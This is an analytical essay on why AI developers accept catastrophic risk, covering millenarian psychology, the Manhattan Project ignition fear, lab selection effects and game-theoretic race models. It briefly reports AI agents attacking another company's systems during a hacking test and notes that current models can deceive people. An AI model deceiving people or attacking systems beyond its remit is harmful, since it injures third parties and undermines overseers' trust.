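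In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the sociologist James Hughes, who supports using technology to enhance human beings, argued that utopian and apocalyptic hopes can distort people's judgment of risk and make them fatalistic or passive. But he also thought the same hopes could motivate people to overcome inertia and prevent a disaster.

The future that Kurzweil describes fits most of Cohn's list. It is collective, imminent and total, and it begins on earth. But it is not miraculous, because it depends on machines that people can build, test and argue about. Kurzweil and Moravec are also not typical of the field. In the 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave an extremely good outcome only a 10% chance, which is far less confidence than millenarian prophets usually express.

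The main reply to the comparison is that if a technology really were about to transform the world, an accurate forecast of it would sound millenarian too. Resemblance to a religion is therefore evidence against a forecast only if false forecasts show it more often than true ones. Suppose that 90% of false forecasts of a transformed world follow the millenarian pattern, and 60% of true ones do. Someone who had given such a forecast a 20% chance of being true should then lower it to about 14% on noticing the pattern. That is a reason for some caution but hardly refutes the forecast, and nobody knows the real percentages.

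A forecast that catastrophe will lead to a better world can be half right. In his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells imagined that atomic bombs would destroy the world's great cities and that a peaceful world state would follow. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had read the book, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945, but no world state followed. A reader who dismissed the whole story as a secular apocalypse would have missed a real danger, but accepting all of it would have meant believing that the coming peace justified the bombs.

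In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Neil Levy grants the sceptics that people enjoy apocalyptic stories and that this is some reason to distrust the stories. To tell real belief from enjoyment, he looks at the quality of the evidence people rely on and at whether they act on what they claim to believe. In a 2012 poll, one in seven people worldwide said the end of the world was near, but few appear to have changed their lives because of it. Climate scientists, by contrast, gather careful evidence under hostile scrutiny, and some have decided not to have children. Levy thinks it is probably too soon to say whether the experts who predict disaster from AI are true believers responding to good evidence.

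Behaviour is a poor guide to what AI researchers believe. A researcher who warns of extinction and keeps building AI may not really believe the warning, or may believe it fully and have other reasons to continue. Even a sincere belief can be false, as it was for the few Millerites who gave up their businesses.

Past failed predictions of doom are also weaker evidence than they look. Levy opens by observing that such predictions have always failed, but if one predicting human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it. The failures show that prophets are unreliable, but they are little evidence about the danger of a technology that did not exist when the predictions were made.

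### What the comparison predicts about technologists

If AI expectations work like millenarian ones, people should tend to predict that the great change will come just in time for them to benefit. *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) compared the dates in 95 published AI forecasts with each forecaster's life expectancy and found no such pattern. This is evidence against the millenarian account, at least in its most self-interested form. The paper also found that the most common forecast was 15 to 25 years away, whenever people made it, and that experts' forecasts looked much like everyone else's. An arrival date that keeps receding is consistent with a millenarian movement, but also with people guessing about a hard problem.

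More recently, AI progress has often come earlier than researchers predicted. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. In 2026, Aaronson reported that Levent Alpöge had obtained a proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's models, well before respondents to the 2023 survey typically expected AI to solve such problems. Unlike Martin's followers, who had to explain why nothing had happened, AI researchers have had to explain why some things happened early.

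The 2026 survey of Americans also suggests that researchers who think transformative AI is near would see it as more dangerous and support stronger measures. Field's survey of AI experts partly tests this. In it, 42% agreed that AGI "is too far away to be worth worrying about", and their answers were strongly related to their other beliefs about risk. Safety researchers mostly rejected the statement, with an average agreement of 1.86 out of 5, compared with about 3 among academics and engineers. This difference is in the expected direction, but the statement has the same fault as Barker and Bearce's. It combines a claim about timing with one about whether to worry, so a relation with concern about risk is almost built into it.

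The belief that superintelligence is inevitable may have a similar effect to the belief that God will bring about the end of the world. Churchgoers who thought God had fixed the end saw no point in trying to prevent it. By the same reasoning, researchers who think nobody can stop or slow AI would be expected to support fewer precautions, even if they consider it just as dangerous as their colleagues do. But unlike Pentecostals, whose resignation does not bring the last days closer, researchers can help make AI inevitable by continuing to build it.

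If millenarian psychology applies to AI researchers, those who expect a utopia and feel personally responsible for bringing it about should tolerate more danger than colleagues who estimate the same odds of catastrophe. No study appears to have tested this on people who build AI. The existing questionnaire would need changes first, because it asks whether the end of the world will be good, and most AI researchers do not expect utopia to come that way. Respondents would have to say separately how good success would be and whether anything of value would survive a failure. If only the second answer predicted their tolerance for risk, the religious comparison would explain the attitudes of people who welcome machine successors, but not those of people who hope for cures and abundance.

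## How do the people building the technology justify the gamble?

Physicists wondered whether their work might end the world before AI researchers did. In 1942, a few physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work, and Edward Teller asked what it would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so if a bomb made the air hot enough, each fusion might set off others until the whole atmosphere had burned. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Bethe recalled that Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, called this "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

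### Compton's three in a million

Compton later described his decision to the novelist Pearl Buck, who published his account in 1959. According to the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation showed that it was slightly less.

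If the account is accurate, Compton tolerated very little risk. Aaronson's 2% is nearly 7,000 times Compton's three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed more than 25,000 people a day on average. On a simple count of lives that ignores the people the bomb itself would kill, shortening the war by about six hours would have justified that risk. Compton evidently thought extinction much worse than the same number of expected deaths in war. He told Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

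There are good reasons to doubt the figure. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that Compton never saw the calculations. In those calculations, the physicists compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. They exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, and still found that the losses were always greater. They did not produce a probability. The report that ended by calling further work "highly desirable" dates from August 1946, a year after the first test, so nobody ignored that recommendation by going ahead with the test.

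Bethe later wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Soon after the war, however, Time reported that he had told a Senate committee only that it seemed "extremely unlikely". Even a convincing physical argument may contain a mistake. If the chance of a mistake was one in a thousand, the risk was within Compton's limit only if fewer than about one in 330 such mistakes would have hidden a real danger. AI developers are in a weaker position because their risk estimates are judgments, with no comparable calculation to check.

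The physicists were not hoping for a utopia either. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer pressed ahead because they feared that German scientists would build a bomb first. Hillaby (1956), reviewing Compton's book about the project, noted that Szilard was ready to drop one on Germany because he thought a Nazi victory would be worse. In the break-even formula, this fear lowers the value of stopping without raising the value of success. The fear was largely mistaken, since Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942. The first test went ahead even though Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

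### What AI leaders have said

The heads of AI companies have described both the dangers and the potential benefits of AI, though often in different years. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Platformer contrasts that warning with his essays from 2021 and 2024 on how AI could improve society. By November 2025, OpenAI was describing both together, warning that superintelligent systems could be catastrophic even though their potential was enormous, according to Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025). In June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". They also called for an international body that could slow the most advanced development if necessary, The Decoder reported.

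Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in 2024 that the probable good outcome outweighed a 10% or 20% chance of the end of humanity. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Musk and Altman both supported Amodei's call for slower progress. Amodei has been the most explicit about both the benefits and the dangers. After an essay about the benefits of powerful AI, he wrote another about its dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), which calls its arrival "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". In November 2026, he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

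If he thinks people may well make the wrong choices, that assurance is consistent with his earlier 25% chance that things go "really, really badly." But in these statements, neither he nor Altman nor Musk says how much risk would make him stop. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of these companies would act differently if the estimated danger rose from 10% to 30%.

Public statements may also be a poor guide to private opinion. In his resignation post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, suspects instead that Anthropic uses existential risk as marketing and that a slower frontier would protect the companies already in the lead. Coxon's case is hard to explain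 as marketing because, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value.

### Four reasons for going ahead

The leaders give four main reasons for continuing: success would bring large benefits, delay would do harm, somebody less careful would otherwise build the technology, and their own company's work makes AI safer for everyone. Only the first two depend on how good success would be. The table shows what happens to each reason when someone who thought success would be twice as good as the status quo comes to think it would be ten times as good.

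| Reason | Example | Success twice as good | Success ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefit is large | A single gamble, now or never | Accept up to 50% risk | Accept up to 90% |
| Delay does harm | Bostrom's model, 50% starting risk, 3% discount rate | Wait 6.7 years | Wait 4.1 years |
| A less careful rival would build it | Rival runs a 20% risk, and its success would be equally good | Accept up to 20% | Accept up to 20% |
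| Our work lowers the risk | Total risk falls from 20% to 18% | Worth doing | Worth doing |

In the rival example, the size of the payoff does not matter because success is worth the same whoever achieves it. Even if a rival's success were worth less, making both values ten times larger would change nothing. The upside matters if it raises the advantage of winning proportionally more than it raises the values themselves. The argument about lowering risk does not depend on any upside, since someone who expected no benefits from AI would still prefer an 18% chance of disaster to a 20% chance.

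A very large upside can also make lesser harms seem unimportant. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist and writer Newport argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. The arithmetic supports him, because if success is worth 1,000 times the status quo, raising its chance by a tenth of a percentage point is worth as much as the entire status quo, which would justify almost any smaller harm. Newport thinks this attitude explains an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test. But he offers no direct evidence of what the experimenters were thinking, and he concedes that OpenAI's plans to sell shares may have added to the pressure for a good result.

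The harm of delay is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Even so, he now wants to slow down. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the available models to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His position is close to Bostrom's advice to move quickly until there is something worth testing and then take time over it.

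Amodei's argument about rivals mainly concerns authoritarian states, which he says must not build powerful AI first. He is concerned with how bad the world would be if they won, as well as how careful they would be. Coxon's former colleagues worry about a rival company. People at two competing companies can each believe that theirs is the more careful one, though at most one group can be right. The Manhattan Project also shows how wrong developers can be about a rival whose work they cannot inspect.

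Amodei's fourth reason is the hardest to check because it depends on what the world would be like without Anthropic. He says the company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

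Whether an AI company lowers the risk of catastrophe depends partly on how much it speeds up development. Suppose the risk would be 20% without the company, and its example reduces this by a fifth, to 16%. Suppose also that each year of safety research before superintelligence arrives cuts the risk by a tenth. If the company makes superintelligence arrive one year sooner, the risk rises to about 17.8%, which is still below 20%. If superintelligence arrives three years sooner, the risk is about 22%, and the world would have been safer without the company. The break-even point is just over two years. Nobody knows the real figures, but the claim that the company makes the world safer needs evidence about acceleration as well as safety practices.

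Evidence of success on safety is also incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, acknowledged that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. A company can reduce the risk without a complete solution, but this admission makes it harder to believe that the remaining risk is "very small". If the risk is larger than that, the decision to go ahead has to rest on the other reasons, including the upside.

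### Who joins and who leaves

People who expect great benefits from AI, or little danger, have more reason to work on it than others do. A laboratory's staff can therefore be unusually tolerant of risk even if nobody's attitude has changed since they joined.

In a hypothetical group of 600 qualified researchers, a third put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, a third at 10% and a third at 30%. Within each third, half would accept a risk of up to 5%. The other half would accept up to 20%, perhaps because they expect more from success. Everyone whose estimate is within their limit joins the laboratory.

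| Risk estimate | Would accept 5% | Would accept 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 join | 100 join |
| 10% | None join | 100 join |
| 30% | None join | None join |

The average risk estimate is 14% among all 600 researchers but under 5% among the 300 who join the laboratory. The average tolerance is 12.5% in the whole group and 15% in the laboratory. Everyone in the laboratory who puts the risk at 10% has the higher tolerance, because researchers with that estimate and the lower tolerance did not join.

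If new evidence then raises every estimate of the risk by ten percentage points, the 100 employees who would accept only 5% resign. The remaining 200 would all accept 20%. The bad news has therefore raised the laboratory's average tolerance, and its most cautious employees are no longer there to object to the next decision.

This example assumes that people join only if they think the gamble is worth taking. Some join because they are worried and want to make AI safer, which has the opposite effect on the average risk estimate. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. Someone with a very low tolerance for risk can also join for that reason if they believe AI will arrive whether or not they help. Selection by hope is therefore likely to be stronger at companies without a reputation for safety.

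The known departures fit the idea that worried people leave, but there are only a handful. Fortune (2026) lists several. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI a year later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and Coxon followed in September. People who resign in alarm have a reason to announce it, while those who leave for higher pay or out of boredom usually don't. Without knowing how many people leave quietly and what they believe, it is impossible to tell whether the worried leave at a higher rate.

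There is even less evidence on who joins the laboratories. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful in the 2023 survey, which could be partly because hopeful people are more likely to choose industry, but working there could also make people more hopeful. A better study would survey people about the upside, the danger and their risk tolerance before they applied for jobs, and again some years later, to separate the effect of selection from that of working in a laboratory.

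Companies may also remove employees who express their tolerance for catastrophic risk too openly. Michael Druggan, an xAI employee, lost his job after expressing sympathy online for AI replacing humans, according to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). Such removals may change what employees say more than what they think.

### When one optimist is enough

Differences of opinion matter more when several laboratories can act independently. Suppose five laboratories are each deciding whether to launch a system that could affect the whole world, and all put the risk of disaster at 20%. They value success at 1.05, 1.1, 1.15, 1.2 and 1.5 times the status quo. The average, 1.2, gives a break-even risk of about 17%, so they would not launch if they pooled their estimates. But the most hopeful laboratory has a break-even risk of 33%, so it would launch on its own.

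Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the person with the most favourable opinion of the action decides for the others. If they are all estimating the same thing, such as how many diseases AI could cure, the highest estimate is probably too high, so the result can be bad even if nobody is selfish or careless.

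The problem gets worse as the number of laboratories grows. Suppose a launch would be a mistake, and each laboratory independently has a one-in-six chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. With five laboratories, the chance of a mistaken launch is 1 − (5/6)^5, or 60%, and with ten it is 84%. Adding laboratories makes less difference if they rely on the same evidence and make the same errors. The problem is also worse because the laboratories' leaders are not a random sample of people who have thought about AI.

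Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what the rest of the group would decide, for example by following the majority. If only one laboratory wants to launch, it should ask why the others are holding back. But the majority can be wrong, and a lone dissenter may have better evidence. The curse also works in reverse. When anyone can block an action, the most pessimistic person decides, and the group may forgo something good.

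A single launch also changes the choice for other laboratories. In the example, the laboratory that values success at 1.1 would accept a risk of only 9% if nobody else were building the system. Once the most hopeful laboratory goes ahead with a 20% risk, the cautious laboratory's limit also rises to 20%, provided that success would be equally good whoever achieved it and that a competing launch could still forestall the first. The cautious laboratory might then launch too, even though it is no more hopeful about AI than before.

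The Manhattan Project was less exposed to this problem because one government controlled the American programme. No physicist could have tested a bomb or stopped the test alone, whatever they thought of the risk of igniting the atmosphere. The decision depended on the judgment of a few officials and scientists, who could also be wrong, rather than on that of the most optimistic participant.

### Does utilitarianism make extinction seem acceptable?

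*Suicidal Compassion* argues that the danger comes partly from the moral philosophy of people at AI companies. Total utilitarians want to maximise the sum of wellbeing, no matter whose it is. If AIs could be conscious, far happier than people and far more numerous, total utilitarians would favour giving them nearly all the world's resources. AI Frontiers cites a paper in which Carl Shulman and Bostrom considered a compromise that would leave humans 0.01% of resources and give such AIs the rest. It argues that humans might lose even that small share if utilitarians had to choose between human survival and a much larger total of wellbeing.

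This claim changes the value of disaster in the break-even formula, not the value of success. If happy AIs would inherit the world, human extinction is no longer worth 0. Suppose success is worth 10, the status quo 1, and a world of AIs without humans 5. Going ahead would then be better than the status quo even if human extinction were certain. This view resembles the millenarian belief that destruction leads to paradise, except that the people who die do not share in that paradise.

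AI Frontiers quotes estimates by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, to show that such opinions are common. He thinks that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because it would be fitter to survive. These are his impressions, not survey results. The 10% figure, if right, would matter most where individuals could act alone. It would mean an 88% chance that at least one of 20 randomly chosen professionals was comfortable with extinction for moral reasons, though being comfortable with extinction is very different from trying to cause it.

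The rest of the evidence that utilitarians at AI companies would risk extinction is mostly indirect. AI Frontiers lists two marriages, one of them now over, and a shared house that connect senior people at Anthropic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has many utilitarian members. These ties don't show that anyone would trade human survival for the happiness of machines, and AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. Its clearest example of someone who accepts extinction is the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who said "it would be OK" if humans were really holding the universe back. But it classifies Sutton as an accelerationist, someone who values the growth of intelligence itself, and not as a utilitarian.

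The leaders' stated reasons do not fit the charge well either. Amodei writes about cures, poverty and freedom, which are benefits for people. He might have other, private reasons. But AI Frontiers also says that utilitarians can argue for their theory openly because it sounds compassionate. If the leaders held that theory, we would expect at least some trace of it in what they publish.

A more basic reply is that counting everyone's wellbeing impartially often favours caution. In the timing models, the planner launches at a risk of about 2% when future generations count and the launch can wait, compared with 19% when only existing people count. Häggström observes that Bostrom reached his conclusions in favour of speed by leaving out future people, and without siding with those who want AIs to replace humanity. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner who maximises human welfare is also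 very cautious unless utility has no upper limit.

These replies answer the claim that utilitarianism is reckless in general, but they do not fully answer the argument in AI Frontiers. Growiec and Prettner's planner counts only human welfare, and the patient planner waits because extinction would destroy nearly all the value of the future. A utilitarian confident that AIs would have good lives would have much less reason to wait. It therefore matters whether the people making decisions believe this, and how confidently. Researchers could survey laboratory staff on how they would value a future with flourishing AIs and no humans.

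As an alternative, AI Frontiers proposes "Eigenism", which gives more weight to the wellbeing of people one is more closely connected to. It would give humans a strong reason to refuse to let AIs replace them, but it is less clear whether it would make them more cautious about a gamble. People who care most about their living relatives, and much less about strangers in distant centuries, have values closer to those in Bostrom's person-affecting models, where the planner often accepts a risk of around 20% to save people who would otherwise die.

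## Does a larger prize make a race more dangerous?

When a rival may take a risk regardless, how much risk a laboratory accepts depends partly on what the rival does and partly on the winner's margin.

### A race between two laboratories

In a hypothetical race with illustrative numbers, two laboratories can each develop a powerful AI either carefully or fast. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes fast, it wins with probability q. A careful winner always succeeds safely, but a fast winner has a probability r of causing a disaster in which everyone loses D. A safe success is worth B to the winner and b to the loser, so the winner's margin is B − b.

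If the rival is careful, being careful as well is worth (B + b)/2 on average. Going fast is worth

q[(1 − r)B − rD] + (1 − q)b,

which is the better choice when

r < (q − ½)(B − b)/(q(B + D)).

With q = 0.7, B = D = 100 and b = 0, the limit is 14%. With the same values, a laboratory that had no rival and could develop the AI only by going fast would break even at a risk of 50%. The limit is much lower in the race because a careful laboratory still has an even chance of winning, without any danger.

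Against a fast rival, the limit rises to 25%. Being careful now gives less protection, since the rival will probably win and may cause the disaster itself. The general condition is

r < (q − ½)(B − b)/(B/2 − (q − ½)b + (1 − q)D).

At a risk of 10%, which is below both limits, the expected payoffs to a laboratory are as follows.

| Its own choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 23 |
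| Fast | 56 | 35 |

Each laboratory does better by going fast, whatever its rival does, so both go fast and get 35 each, though they would get 50 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 20%, which lies between the limits, each laboratory wants to do whatever the other does. Two careful laboratories therefore have no reason to speed up. If both are already going fast, each expects only 20, but slowing down alone would reduce that to 16.

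If the loser also benefits from a safe success, so that b = 80, the limits fall to about 3% against a careful rival and 6% against a fast one. The next table keeps D at 100 and varies the prize.

| Value to winner (B) | Value to loser (b) | Winner's margin | Limit against a careful rival | Limit against a fast rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 14% | 25% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 3% | 6% |
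| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 26% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 5% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Making the prize ten times larger raises the limits if the winner keeps the same proportion of it. If the margin stays at 20 while the prize grows, the limits fall, because the laboratories have more to lose from a disaster and no more to gain from winning. When b equals B, as in a utopia that everyone shares equally, going fast is not worthwhile at any risk above zero.

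Even an unlimited prize that goes entirely to the winner would raise the limits only to 29% and 40%, because a careful laboratory in this race also has some chance of winning it. In a gamble without a rival, the limit would approach 100% as the prize grew.

Fear of a rival widens the margin, just as greed does. The value b is negative if a rival's safe success would be worse than nobody succeeding, as Amodei believes of authoritarian states. With B = 100 and b = −50, the limits are 21% and 33%.

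### Enmity and the number of competitors

Real developers can choose among many degrees of caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each of n teams chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Each team also has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

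The number e is the teams' "enmity". At e = 0, they don't mind who wins, and at e = 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster. In the two-laboratory example, e equals (B − b)/(B + D), the winner's margin as a share of the difference between winning and disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth e more than losing if the winner succeeds, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team has a 1/n chance of winning and, if it wins, is ε more likely to cause a disaster. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

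Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas for μ = 1, the value at which the most capable team taking every precaution would tie with the least capable team taking none.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all know everyone's |
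|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every case. The model fixes the value of success at 1, but the expression for enmity, e, includes the size of the prize, B. With B = D = 100 and a payoff to the losers of b = 0, enmity is 0.5, and five teams with no information run a 60% risk. If B rises to 1,000 and the losers still get nothing, enmity rises to 0.91 and the risk to 78%. If B is 1,000 and b is 980, enmity falls to 0.02 and the teams take full precautions.

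*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to companies. They may have little enmity if arriving first brings only a modest advantage, or if a disaster would damage an economy they all depend on. A windfall clause, which shares out the exceptional profits from advanced AI, would directly reduce the winner's advantage.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability. In that case, weak teams take the risks, and a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win. For example, if capability matters a great deal (μ = 6) and enmity is 0.5, the disaster risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. By contrast, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting an industry among more firms increases the risk, because a fixed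 pool of resources shifts from safety to speed.

### Would a worse disaster restrain the competitors?

In the two-laboratory example, a larger D lowers the risk that a laboratory will accept. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race to artificial general intelligence it would have no effect. Two players compete to deploy a system worth V. Deployment costs I and succeeds safely with probability π, in which case the follower gets a share S of the value. Otherwise, both players suffer D. The leader's expected payoff is

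(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D.

Each player wants to lead if the leader's payoff is higher. The disaster term is the same in both expressions, so it cancels. Leading is therefore better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that does not include D.

Suppose that I = 10, π = 80%, D = 100 and the winner takes everything. Each player wants to deploy first once V passes 12.5, but the leader's expected payoff from deployment is positive only when V is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because both players rush to deploy even though each expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed. If D rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5 but the lower limit stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster makes the race more irrational without slowing it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a critical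 market size, firms race even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

The cancellation holds only if a player who waits faces exactly the same danger from the rival. If careful and fast winners were equally dangerous in the two-laboratory example, D would cancel there too, and speed would be the better choice whenever B was greater than b. But if one player's restraint led the rival to wait as well, more safety research could reduce the danger for both, and D would affect the choice again. Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war does deter an attack.

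Different beliefs about safety can make a race more dangerous. Suppose a laboratory thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%. At D = 100, the laboratory will deploy for a prize of 6.25, half the previous threshold. At D = 200, it will deploy for no prize at all, because it thinks it is protecting the world from a less careful rival. Each laboratory may believe the other is less careful, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

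Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of disaster if they win, or to pause and develop it safely. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, and each state loses C in a disaster. If the states are equally capable, the model is algebraically the same as the two-laboratory example, with C = D/B and W = (B − b)/B.

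The table shows how large C must be for an equally capable state to prefer pausing. Racing helps more when the states are fairly certain about what it takes to build superintelligence. A lone racer then has an 82% chance of winning, compared with 68% when they are less certain.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Lone racer's chance of winning | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
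|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 82% | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a mutual pause is stable if a disaster would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Below that ratio, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to do what the other does, so trust matters. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

When one state is ahead, the two can make different choices. Suppose C is 2 and the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard races, because racing raises its chance from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion".

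They argue that a moratorium is becoming more feasible because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. But C is the cost of disaster relative to the value of winning, so it stays the same if the expected prize grows as fast as the fear. If a disaster costs 200 and a safe win is worth 100, C is 2, which is enough for a mutual pause in the first row. If the win becomes worth 1,000 and the loser still gets nothing, C falls to 0.2 and both states race. If the loser instead gets 900, each state pauses whatever the other does.

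The model also makes pausing look easier than it would be, because it leaves out what is lost by waiting. Two states that pause still complete the technology, and one of them still wins the full prize.

Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about D because they make different assumptions about restraint. Tan assumes that waiting leaves the danger unchanged. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses removes the danger if it wins, so a worse disaster gives it more reason to pause. In a model of cooperation by Lisa Abraham and colleagues at RAND, a bad enough disaster also makes mutual restraint stable. Tan says this model describes the choice before a race begins. That may be right, but a player in a race already under way would also have reason to wait if waiting could slow the rival.

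### If a disaster costs firms only their profits

For a company that cares only about profit, the worst an AI catastrophe can do is end its future earnings. The size of the prize may then make no difference to the race, because a larger prize also means the company would lose more in a catastrophe.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two such firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g. Each firm can advance its capability at any speed from 0 to 1 and can change that speed at any time. A disaster is possible whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises, with α greater than β.

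If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, this gain is 0.5. When the effective rate of disaster (an average that accounts for how the danger develops during a race) is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. Competition is only part of the reason. Racing together also earns the firms more than pacing together, so an agreement between them would not necessarily protect anyone else.

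When the rate is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing can persist. At 0.9, firms that start level and keep pace with safety have an expected value of 0.40 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.345 if they race. But if a firm has a small lead over a rival that always races, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing on. Above a rate of 1, which is (1 − g)α, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium because a leader would do better to slow down for a while.

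Multiplying every profit by a thousand changes none of these limits, but a fiercer contest can raise the upper one. If α rises to 3 and β to 2, profits grow just as fast as before when both firms advance, so the lower limit stays at 0.5. But a firm now loses more by falling behind, and the upper limit rises from 1 to 1.5. Two firms can therefore remain stuck in a race at a higher level of danger. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to other people.

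In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that cannot restart once they stop. In one example, the prize grows by 0.3 for each unit of technological progress, while the rate of disaster starts at 0.2 and rises. If the firms share the prize equally regardless of who is ahead, they stop when the disaster rate reaches 0.3, by which time the accumulated risk is 22%. If being ahead brings a larger share, they may continue until the rate reaches 0.8 and the accumulated risk is 78%. The initial size of the prize has no effect on either figure.

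A larger market can even make firms more cautious. In another example, better technology lowers production costs, and the firms stop improving it when the accumulated risk is about 25%. If demand is sufficiently higher, they stop at once, because further savings add little to profits that are already large.

### Does it help to know what rivals are doing?

Armstrong and colleagues find that information tends to make a race more dangerous. When every team knows every capability, the leader knows how close the runner-up is and reduces its precautions if the gap is small. The teams are safest when they know no capabilities, not even their own. At low enmity, though, it can be safer for teams to know every capability than to know only their own. For the two teams in the earlier table, the risk was 42% when they knew both capabilities and 56% when each knew only its own.

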